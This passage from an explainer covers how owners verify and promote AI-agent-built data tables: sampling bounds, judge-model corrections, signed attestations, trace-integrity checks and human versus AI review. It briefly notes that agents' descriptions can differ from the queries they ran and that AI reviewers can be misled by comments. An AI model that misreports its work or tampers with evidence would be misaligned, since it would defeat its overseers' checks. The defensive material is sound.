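If the true error rate is *p*, a sample of *n* rows contains no errors with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

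*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If the sample contains *k* errors, the bound is the error rate at which a sample of that size would contain *k* or fewer errors 5% of the time. Statistics libraries compute this as the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound.

| Errors in 300 rows | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Wrong tickets in 100,000, at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1,600 |
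| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 2,600 |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% | 5,600 |

A small sample also makes the owner more likely to reject an acceptable column. Suppose the owner accepts the column only if the bound is below 2%. With 300 rows, the sample can contain at most one error, so a column with a true error rate of 1% would pass only about 20% of the time. With 1,000 rows, the sample can contain up to 12 errors, and the same column would pass about 79% of the time.

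The labels can be wrong too. If two people label the same 50 tickets and disagree on five, the owner should define "error" more clearly before relying on an estimated error rate of 1%.

### Errors in a small slice

Suppose 100 of the tickets report that a product injured someone, and the model files all of them under "product fault" instead of "safety". These tickets are 0.1% of the table, so a random sample of 300 misses every one of them with probability

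0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

The owner would need to sample about 3,000 rows for a 95% chance of including even one of the injury reports. The 1% bound on the error rate would still be right, because the injury reports add only 0.1 percentage points, but it doesn't ensure that the values for the most important tickets are correct.

A stratified sample addresses this by dividing the table into groups, called strata, and drawing from each. Suppose 400 tickets contain words such as "burn" or "hospital". The owner labels 100 of these and finds 20 errors, then labels 300 of the other 99,600 and finds 3. The overall estimate weights each group's error rate by its share of the table:

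0.004 × 20% + 0.996 × 1% ≈ 1.1%

Simply pooling the labels would give 23 errors in 400, or 5.8%. The groups shouldn't depend only on the model's own categories, because checking the tickets it labelled "safety" would reveal false alarms but not the injuries it missed.

The weights can change the estimate substantially. *Probing the Knowledge Boundary* (2026) describes a human check of a model that accepts or rejects short factual statements. The annotators, who couldn't see the model's verdicts, agreed with 47 of 48 acceptances and 39 of 48 rejections, or 89.6% overall. That average applies only if the model accepts half of all statements. If it accepted 90% of them, agreement would be about 96%, and if it accepted 10%, about 83%.

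An owner can also group rows by the model's stated confidence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) found that models' stated confidence was often badly wrong but still separated better answers from worse ones. The estimate stays valid because the confidence scores only define the groups, and rows are drawn at random within each group.

They simulated thousands of audits of GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions, 80.54% of which were right. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when each group's sample was the same size and 2.46 when it was proportional to the group's size. An ordinary random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so sampling equally from each group was less accurate than ignoring the groups. An owner who wants both a precise overall rate and a close look at injury reports should therefore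 add labels for the small group rather than take them from the large one.

### Sampling by consequence

If a model reads renewal dates from supplier contracts, a wrong date on a $1 million contract probably matters more than one on a $10,000 contract. The owner can draw contracts with probability proportional to their value, so that the larger one is 100 times as likely to come up at each draw. The share of draws with a wrong date then estimates the share of total contract value that is in contracts with wrong dates. If 300 draws contain no errors, the owner can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the total value is in such contracts.

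*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) applies a similar idea when the final figure is more complicated than a sum. Its method, ATLAS, prioritises the labels that could change the figure most. One motivating case is a conservation programme that bases payments on wildlife sightings.

ATLAS also lets the auditor stop at any time, which the bounds in the table above don't. An owner who labels 50 rows at a time and stops at the first satisfactory bound gets several chances to draw a lucky sample, and so will be wrong more than 5% of the time. To avoid this, the owner can either choose the sample size in advance or use a method designed for early stopping.

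### Correcting a model used as a judge

Labelling takes time, so an owner may ask a second model to judge whether each category is right. The share of rows it accepts is not the share that is correct, because the judge makes mistakes in both directions. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It needs three numbers:

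- *q*₁, the share of correct rows that the judge accepts
- *q*₀, the share of wrong rows that the judge rejects
- *p*, the share of all rows that the judge accepts

If *θ* is the true share of correct rows, the judge accepts *q*₁ of those and 1 − *q*₀ of the rest, so

*p* = *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Suppose people label 400 random tickets and find that the model categorised 360 correctly and 40 wrongly. The judge accepts 342 of the 360 (*q*₁ = 0.95) and rejects 28 of the 40 (*q*₀ = 0.70). It accepts 87% of the other tickets in the table. The corrected estimate is

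(0.87 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.57 / 0.65 ≈ 87.7%

This estimate has a 95% margin of about ±4.1 percentage points. The 400 human labels alone give 90.0% with a margin of ±2.9 points, so running the judge on nearly 100,000 tickets has made the result less precise. The correction relies on two rates estimated from the same 400 labels, and dividing by 0.65 magnifies the errors in those rates.

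Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs. The corrected judge needed fewer human labels than a plain random sample in only 6 pairs, and in none on a second set of questions with images. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, it was right 84% of the time but needed four times as many human labels as a random sample. A judge that accepts almost every answer will look accurate when most answers are right, but it does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

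The correction is also less reliable when the judge is weak. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the variance of the corrected estimate grows with 1/*J*², where *J* = *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1. When *J* is 0.2, an error of one percentage point in the acceptance rate becomes an error of five percentage points in the estimate.

### Prediction-powered inference

A more general method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the judge's verdicts and uses the human labels to measure how far off they are. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that it gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model that supplies the predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimate of an average as

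*θ* = *λ* × (average verdict on unlabelled rows) + average of (label − *λ* × verdict) on labelled rows

Labels and verdicts are 1 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong", and *λ* sets how much weight the judge gets. In the example, people found 90% of the 400 labelled tickets correct and the judge accepted 354 of them, or 88.5%, so the judge was 1.5 points too strict on the sample. With *λ* = 1, the owner adds those 1.5 points to the judge's acceptance rate on the other tickets, which gives 87% + 1.5% = 88.5%. With *λ* = 0, the owner ignores the judge. A value of about 0.57 gives the smallest margin here.

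| Method | Estimated share correct | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 400 human labels alone | 90.0% | ±2.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 87.7% | ±4.1 points |
| Prediction-powered, *λ* = 1 | 88.5% | ±2.7 points |
| Prediction-powered, *λ* = 0.57 | 89.1% | ±2.3 points |

The last method is about as precise as 640 human labels would be on their own. Choi and colleagues' discouraging result concerns the Rogan–Gladen correction, so it doesn't show that judges are useless. But they point out that choosing *λ* from few labels adds uncertainty.

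The interval is valid because people label a random sample of rows. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with biased judges, and with judges whose errors had a correlation of 0.82 instead of 0.16. The results stayed valid in both cases. Judges that share a misunderstanding provide less information, so people have to label more rows, but the human labels still reveal the mistake.

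Lee and colleagues show that the older correction stays unbiased when the labelled rows and the full table come from different distributions, while prediction-powered inference can become biased. The older correction does require the judge's two rates to be the same in both sets of rows. Prediction-powered inference is the better choice when the owner can draw the labelled rows at random from the table itself.

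### Systems that come with guarantees

Some systems let a user filter or join tables with an instruction in plain language, such as "keep the tickets that report an injury". Running a strong model on every row is expensive, so these systems use a cheaper model for the easy rows and guarantee that the result stays close to what the strong model would produce.

*Semantic Operators* (2024) introduces LOTUS, an open-source system of this kind. The user sets targets for recall (the share of matching rows that the filter keeps) and precision (the share of kept rows that match), and a permitted chance of missing them. LOTUS then filters a table as follows:

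1. The cheap model gives every row a score for how likely it is to match.
2. The expensive model labels a sample of rows.
3. LOTUS uses the sample to choose an upper and a lower threshold for the score.
4. It keeps rows above the upper threshold, drops rows below the lower one, and asks the expensive model about those in between.

In a fact-checking test, using the expensive model throughout gave 91.2% accuracy, and LOTUS's cheaper plan gave 91.0%. This met LOTUS's guarantee of accuracy close to the expensive model's, but about 9% of the answers were still wrong.

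LOTUS assumes that its sample is large enough for averages to follow a normal curve. Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, show that this assumption can fail. They altered a dataset to make it difficult for SUPG, the earlier method on which LOTUS bases its thresholds. SUPG missed its target more than 75% of the time, although the user had allowed a failure rate of only 10%.

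Their own system, BARGAIN, uses bounds that hold for samples of any size. It starts with the rows where the cheap model is most confident and samples enough of them to confirm that the target holds. It then lowers the confidence threshold and repeats until it can no longer confirm the target. If the cheap model's confidence scores are poor, the guarantee still holds but the savings shrink. With a 90% accuracy target, one version avoided between 11% and 99.9% of calls to the expensive model, depending on the dataset. The language models in these tests are now old, but the guarantee doesn't depend on which models the user picks.

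Rare matches are a problem here too. Zeighami and colleagues prove that when matches are rare, any method that samples high-scoring rows more heavily and guarantees recall on every possible dataset must have low precision. On a dataset where 0.1% of rows matched, the strict version of BARGAIN had 0.1% precision, the same as keeping every row. A relaxed version reached 97.8%, but it can miss matches in regions where they are sparse. An owner looking for 100 injury reports should find out which version is running.

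*SemReuse* (Tran-Truong, Kieu et al., 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to stored results. If documents have already been filtered for "sports", a new filter for "baseball" can skip those the first filter rejected. A language model predicts how the two filters relate, but the prediction may be wrong, so SemReuse audits a fresh random sample of the rows it didn't evaluate, and evaluates more if the recall bound misses the target. On large labelled collections, SemReuse cut model calls by a factor of 2.4 to 15.4. The savings were often smaller with real models, because a model might label a document as being about baseball but not about sports.

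| System | What it guarantees, with a chosen probability | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|
| LOTUS filters | Recall and precision relative to the expensive model | A sample large enough for the normal approximation |
| BARGAIN | Accuracy, precision or recall relative to the expensive model | Random sampling, and for the relaxed version few matches in sparse regions |
| SemReuse | Recall and precision relative to the model, for each query | A fresh random audit, and a model that gives a fixed answer for each row |

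None of these guarantees covers the expensive model's own mistakes. If that model answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 95% of rows and the cheaper plan agrees with it on 90%, the plan's accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. The owner still needs people to label a random sample of the final column.

The choice of accuracy target also matters. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) warns that a filter with 95% recall but 30% precision distorts later joins and counts. If 1,000 tickets match, that filter returns about 3,170, of which 950 are correct. Errors also build up across steps, so two filters in a row that each keep 90% of the correct rows keep only about 81% together, if they miss rows independently. *The Stretto Execution Engine for Semantic Data Systems* (2026) therefore applies its guarantee to the output of the whole pipeline.

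### Cheap checks on every row

A program can check every row for a few conditions that a correct row must meet. Requiring the model to return the passage it relied on with each value is useful, because the program can then confirm that the passage appears in the contract. LOTUS has an operation that extracts exact pieces of the source text.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
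|---|---|---|
| The quoted text appears in the source | The model didn't invent the quotation | The passage gives the deadline for cancelling, and the column needs the renewal date |
| The value is in the allowed list | Later steps can process it | The ticket belongs in another category on the list |
| Repeated runs give the same value | The model's answer is stable | The model misreads the ticket the same way every time |

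Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement because, when only one answer can be right, at least one of the differing answers must be wrong. The owner can put rows whose answers differ between runs in their own stratum and label more of them.

An owner with access to the model's internal activations can also train a small classifier to predict which extracted values are wrong, as *Relational Deep Dive* (2025) describes. The classifier needs labelled examples and makes mistakes, so it is best used to choose strata for sampling.

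### When an estimate expires

An estimate from a random sample applies only to the table it was drawn from. Suppose the owner finds three errors in 300 tickets and shows them to the agent, which adds three lines to the prompt and runs the model again. All 300 tickets now match their labels, but the owner can't lower the upper bound on the error rate from 2.6% to 1%, because the agent fitted the prompt to those tickets. The new prompt may also have changed the values for thousands of other tickets, so the owner needs to draw a new sample from the new table.

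If the agent never saw the labels, the owner can reuse them to test a new model or prompt on the same tickets, because the correct categories haven't changed. A provider may update a hosted model without changing its name, so the owner should record the exact version and prompt with each estimate. SemReuse records both with its stored results and reuses a result only when both are compatible.

New input can invalidate an error-rate estimate even if the model and prompt stay the same. Suppose the model gets 1% of the existing tickets wrong, and the retailer then opens a shop in Portugal. If 10% of tickets now arrive in Portuguese and the model gets 12% of those wrong, the overall error rate rises to 2.1%. The old sample contained no Portuguese tickets, so reweighting it cannot give the new rate. If the proportions of existing groups change but the error rate within each group does not, the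 owner can correct a stratified estimate by updating its weights.

A judge's measured rates go out of date in the same way. They change when the judge's version or prompt changes, and when a different model fills in the column, because the new model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

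## Deciding to promote, and watching afterwards

After the agent's branch passes the owner's checks, the owner still has to decide whether a person should review it before the merge. The owner also needs a plan for finding and undoing mistakes that appear only in production.

### What a reviewer should receive

A reviewer can learn little from a code change alone. Fault 2 is one missing status in a list, and Fault 1 is hard to see in the code because the duplicates are in the customer table. The reviewer needs a packet that shows the code alongside the evidence about the tables.

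| Item | In the orders pipeline |
|---|---|
| Request and criteria | The original request, and the owner's rule that partially refunded orders count |
| Code change | Every difference from the production code, including changes to tests and settings |
| Input snapshot | The versions of the orders and customer tables that the run read |
| Check results and their history | The key check passed, and it last failed a week ago on a planted duplicate |
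| Comparison summary | Orders added, removed and changed, grouped by status and country |
| Differences nobody predicted | 1,500 existing orders now have a different country |

The last item deserves the most attention, because the owner has already explained the predicted differences.

The owner's program should assemble the packet from the tables and logs, and keep any explanation from the agent in a separate, labelled part. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on known bugs and found cases where the reviewers trusted misleading descriptions or code comments, as a person in a hurry could easily do.

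### Binding the evidence to one version

The packet is useful only if it describes the exact code and tables that the owner will promote. A cryptographic hash of each file can confirm this, because any edit almost certainly changes the hash.

An attestation is a signed statement about something identified by its hash. The open-source project in-toto defines a common format for these statements. SLSA, a framework for securing the software supply chain, defines a type of statement called provenance, which records what system built a piece of software, from which source code and with which settings. The owner's verifier could sign a similar statement for the orders pipeline, covering:

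- the hashes of `clean_orders` and `daily_revenue`
- the commit of the pipeline code and the versions of its libraries
- the versions of the source tables
- the hash of the verifier, including its criteria
- the verdict and the time

Before merging, a program verifies the signature and recomputes the hashes. If the agent has edited a table since the check, the hashes differ and the program refuses to merge. A lakehouse's version number for a table may not be a hash of its contents, so an owner worried about tampering should hash the data files.

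OpenLineage is an open standard for recording what data jobs read and write. Each run sends messages that name the job and its input and output tables. Optional fields can add details such as table versions and test results. The owner can link these messages to trace a revenue figure back to its sources, or to find every table and report that depends on `clean_orders`. The platform should send the messages, because the agent's code could leave out a table it had read.

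A valid signature shows that somebody with the key made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the criteria were adequate or the source data correct. A verifier with no rule about partial refunds would still sign the table from Fault 2. If the agent can use the signing key, a signed statement is no more reliable than the agent's own claim.

### Checking that the computation matches the description

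Agents often describe what they did, and the description can differ from the query that ran. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, propose seven properties that the record of a computation should have:

| Property | What the owner would check |
|---|---|
| Explicit | The record names the tables, join key, filters and measure |
| Executable | It includes a query or program, not just a description |
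| Schema-valid | Every table and column it names exists |
| Operator-faithful | The joins, filters and sums do what the request asks |
| Replayable | Running it again on the same data, with the same software, gives the same result |
| Answer-consistent | The revenue the agent reports is the revenue the query returned |
| Auditable | A reviewer can inspect the computation and its assumptions |

To make these checks possible, the agent fills in an "execution contract" before or alongside the query, listing the tables, join key, filters, grouping and measure in a fixed format. (This is separate from the column contracts between pipeline steps.) If the contract lists "completed" and "partially refunded" orders but the query keeps only "completed" ones, a program can detect the mismatch and reject the query. If the contract also lists only "completed", the program finds no mismatch, but a reviewer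 has a good chance of noticing the omission in such a short list.

Dutta and Moharir tested the idea on 100 database questions with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model. They asked the model for a query alone, a query after a plain-language summary, or a query after an execution contract. A program then compared each query with a reference query. The model gave 20, 22 and 24 correct answers, but 11, 13 and 11 of those came from queries that failed this comparison. A wrong query can return the right answer by luck, for example when a missing filter would have removed no rows from the current data.

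The program sometimes rejected correct queries because it couldn't establish they were equivalent to the reference, so these counts overstate the number of lucky answers. There were also too few correct answers to show which prompt was best. The plain-language summaries did poorly on a separate measure. Although 83 queries ran in that condition, only 67 of the 100 responses were consistent with both the query and the summary.

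An owner usually has no reference query in production. A program can still replay the agent's query on the pinned inputs and compare it with the execution contract. Judging whether the declared filters are the right ones requires the owner's criteria or a reviewer.

### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewing every change is expensive, so the owner needs a rule for when a person must look. If *p* is the chance that a change is wrong, *L* is the loss it would cause, *c* is the share of errors that a review catches and *R* is the cost of the review, then a review pays when

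*c* × *p* × *L* > *R*

If an error costs $2,000, the 5.5% error rate calculated earlier for a less reliable producer gives an expected loss of $110. A $60 review then saves money if it catches more than about 55% of errors. At the careful producer's 0.3% error rate, the expected loss is $6, so even a perfect review would cost more than it saved.

Reviews add waiting time. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the median wait for a first review at Cloudflare was often hours.

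The loss depends on how long the error lasts. If a wrong revenue table costs the retailer $100 a day, a $2,000 loss means the error lasted 20 days. Monitoring that finds the error after three days cuts the loss to $300. At a 5.5% error rate, the expected loss falls to $16.50, so the $60 review now costs more than it could save.

This reasoning fails for irreversible uses, such as paying bonuses, filing a tax return or emailing customers. Faster detection helps much less with these, and the losses can be large enough to outweigh a very low error rate. For example, a 0.3% chance of losing $100,000 has an expected cost of $300. The owner may also have no good estimate of the probability or the loss. A simple policy is to list the irreversible uses and require a person to approve any change that can affect them.

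### Human review under pressure

A rule that sends a change to a person works only if that person has time to examine it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed as a comparison group. Output per active developer eventually doubled, and they attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to AI.

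Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 number, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer commented in about as many reviews as before but approved roughly twice as many changes without commenting.

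Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid earlier work stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems reasonable. It is much weaker evidence that the lost human review had no value, because engineers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem. The company may also have used AI for safer changes, and the measures miss problems such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

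Flat revert rates would be even less reassuring for data tables. Users quickly complain when a website crashes, but finance may take months to notice that reported revenue is 2% too low. The study also covers only one company, which has generous AI budgets, and its review figures are trends over time without a comparison group.

In the GitLake paper, Sheng and colleagues predict that verification will soon be the bottleneck, because agents will explore faster than people can check if a person must review every analysis before it merges. They have experimented with letting users query several unmerged branches at once, so that users don't have to wait for an official version of the table, though the answers may be partial.

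### How many errors AI reviewers catch

Many companies add an AI reviewer to check agent-written code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three recent Claude models as reviewers on 90 agent-written changes to Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the project's usual tests, but stricter tests and a later recheck of the labels classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The reviewers could read the whole codebase and run code, and an effort setting controlled how much work they did before answering.

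| Reviewer and effort | Wrong changes stopped | Correct changes stopped | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 18 of 55 | 2 of 35 | $0.04 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 29 of 55 | 2 of 35 | $0.09 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 30 of 55 | 2 of 35 | $0.12 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 28 of 55 | 3 of 35 | $0.05 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 27 of 55 | 4 of 35 | $0.01 |

Even the best setting let through 45% of the wrong changes. The true share may be lower, because many of the labels are debatable. A model that examined the failing tests classified 32 of the 55 as checking for something the original bug report may not have required. Two of the three authors work at Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that reviews code before it merges, so they had little reason to make AI review look weak.

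Yang and colleagues measured detection on a larger scale, with 1,000 bugs from open-source projects. Counting only its first five comments, the best reviewer, running Opus 5, named 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those found afterwards. The average of the two was 71.9%, up from 47.7% for a model released five months earlier. The study didn't measure false alarms.

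Results were up to 25.5% worse on one company's private code, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines. This is a serious problem for pipelines, because the duplicates that cause Fault 1 don't appear in the code. The AI reviewers also spent most of their time reading and searching, and Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its steps. A pipeline's owner should give an AI reviewer permission to query the branch and should include the comparison summary in the reviewer's packet.

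Other benchmarks give lower figures. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), Pereira, Sinha and colleagues found that the strongest AI reviewer they tested detected about a third of known defects and Google's Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1%. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that AI reviewers identified about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. The studies use different models, tasks and definitions of a catch, so an owner shouldn't assume that any of these rates applies to their team. Planting errors in the team's own pipelines would give a more relevant estimate.

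*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's automated code reviewer, which checks every internal pull request. Authors change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. That suggests many of the comments are useful, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers tend to ignore a noisy tool. They want comments that maximise

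*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

This makes sense when the comments go to a person who is also reviewing the code. If nobody else will look, a missed error does more harm, and the owner should accept more false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Their reviewer found known bugs less often in AI-written code than in human-written code.

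Adding more AI reviewers doesn't necessarily help. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that more than 80 agents unanimously endorsed a false claim of a security hole in the encryption library OpenSSL, even though some had been instructed to look for flaws in the claim.

An AI review can still change the expected-loss calculation. If Opus 5.5 at medium effort performed as well on the orders pipeline as it did on Django, it would stop about 53% of wrong changes and 6% of correct ones. With an initial error rate of 5.5%, about 2.8% of the changes it accepted would be wrong. The expected loss would fall from $110 to $57, so a $60 human review of those changes would then cost more than it could save. That difference is too small to settle the question in practice, and the remaining errors may be ones that people also miss. But a nine-cent review could help an owner reserve human attention for rejected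 changes and irreversible uses.

### Releasing the tables in stages

Software companies often send a new version of a website to 1% of visitors first. Tables don't divide up so easily, because an analyst who joins a new `clean_orders` to an old `daily_revenue` gets inconsistent results. The owner can instead move one consumer at a time, and give each one all the new tables together:

1. The owner publishes the new tables under a separate name or branch, and runs the old and new pipelines side by side on the same incoming data.
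2. Each day, a program compares the two sets of tables. It flags any difference that the owner hasn't already explained.
3. A few consumers switch to the new tables. Good first choices are analysts who know the figures well and can correct their work easily.
4. The remaining consumers switch, and those with irreversible uses go last.
5. The old pipeline keeps running for a while before the owner turns it off.

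Lineage records help the owner find the consumers. If the consumers read the tables through a view (a named query that points to the current table), the owner can switch them to a new table without asking each team to edit its code.

Running the pipelines side by side takes roughly twice as much computing, but it exposes the new code to late records, repeated deliveries and retries that a single test run doesn't contain. The trial should also cover the events that matter to the business, such as the month-end close, which a two-week trial in the middle of a month would miss.

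### Monitoring and keeping the old version

After the switch, the verifier should keep running on every new version of the tables. Checks that take longer can run less often. Finance may compare revenue with the payment ledger once a month, and people may label a fresh sample of support tickets every quarter. Readers also need an easy way to report a figure that looks wrong, and somebody has to be responsible for investigating it.

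The slowest important check determines how long to keep the old version. If finance closes each month's ledger ten days after the month ends, an error on May 1 might not surface for 40 days, until June 10. If an investigation can take another two weeks, the owner should keep the old tables for at least 54 days. A clean-up job that deletes old versions after a week would remove these tables too soon, so the owner should mark them for retention before the switch.

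The owner also needs to keep the old code, its library versions and the source data received since the switch. The old tables contain no orders from after the old pipeline stopped, so the owner has to rerun the old code to fill the gap. Privacy rules may limit how long the company can keep some of this data, especially if a customer has asked for it to be deleted.

### Reverting several tables together

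GitLake has a function that restores a table to its state at an earlier commit. It works on one table at a time, so calling it directly on production for `clean_orders` and then `daily_revenue` would briefly expose a mixture of versions. The owner can avoid this by making the repair on a branch:

1. Pause the scheduled runs, so that the faulty code doesn't write to production again.
2. Create a branch from production and restore both tables there to the last commit before the promotion.
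3. Run the old code on the branch to add the orders that have arrived since then.
4. Rebuild any other table that used the faulty ones, such as `revenue_by_country`.
5. Run the verifier, merge the branch in one operation, and restart the schedule with the old code.

Restoring every table in the lakehouse to the earlier commit would be simpler, but it would also erase other teams' work. Incremental pipelines keep a record of which batches they have already loaded, and the owner must also restore that record along with the tables. Otherwise, the pipelines will skip the batches that the revert removed. An owner who plans to rely on this procedure should rehearse it before an emergency.

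### What a revert can't undo

Restoring the tables doesn't correct a report that finance has already sent to investors. If a demand forecasting model was trained on the faulty orders, it will keep making bad predictions until somebody retrains it. Its earlier predictions may have led the retailer to order too much stock, and may also have been saved in other tables.

If each report and model records the commit of the tables it used, the owner can list everything that came from the faulty version. The company can then send corrections, retrain the models and rerun the affected analyses. Without that record, the owner has to guess from dates, which is unreliable if consumers switched to the new tables at different times.

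### Can a change merge without a person?

On one view, a person needn't approve a change if the checks are strong and the change is easy to reverse. GitLake's paper includes sample code that merges a branch into production as soon as the run succeeds and the verifier passes. Jain (2026), in *How to Kill the Code Review*, argues that teams can stop reading every line if they turn recurring review comments into automatic checks and compare the evidence with the intended result. Jain runs Aviator, which sells developer tools.

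This position holds only if the checks cover the errors that matter and someone finds the remaining errors quickly, before anyone uses the data in a way that can't be reversed. Easy branching and reverting help only after someone finds an error. The owner could restore the Fault 2 tables in minutes, but that doesn't help while everyone believes the $49.0 million figure is correct.

The opposing view is that a person must approve every merge into production. Tagliabue and colleagues leave the final confirmation to an engineer even after the verifier has passed. Elsewhere in the GitLake paper, Sheng and colleagues also say that merges into production need human approval. Yang and colleagues want people to stay involved because even the best AI reviewer missed more than 20% of the bugs. Combining its findings with those of human reviewers raised coverage from 71.9% to 82.1%.

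This position assumes that the reviewer knows something the criteria leave out and has time to use it. An engineer who sees "completed" in the filter may remember that partial refunds count. But the silent approvals that He and colleagues counted show how easily approval becomes a formality. Requiring approval from someone who hasn't opened the packet delays the change and makes it look safer than it is.

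Under the expected-loss rule, unattended merging is reasonable if only an internal dashboard reads the table, the owner has tested the checks with planted errors, and a rehearsed revert takes minutes. The owner should still review a random sample of those merges to find out how often they are wrong. A person should approve changes that feed payments or official reports, as well as any change that produces a difference nobody predicted.
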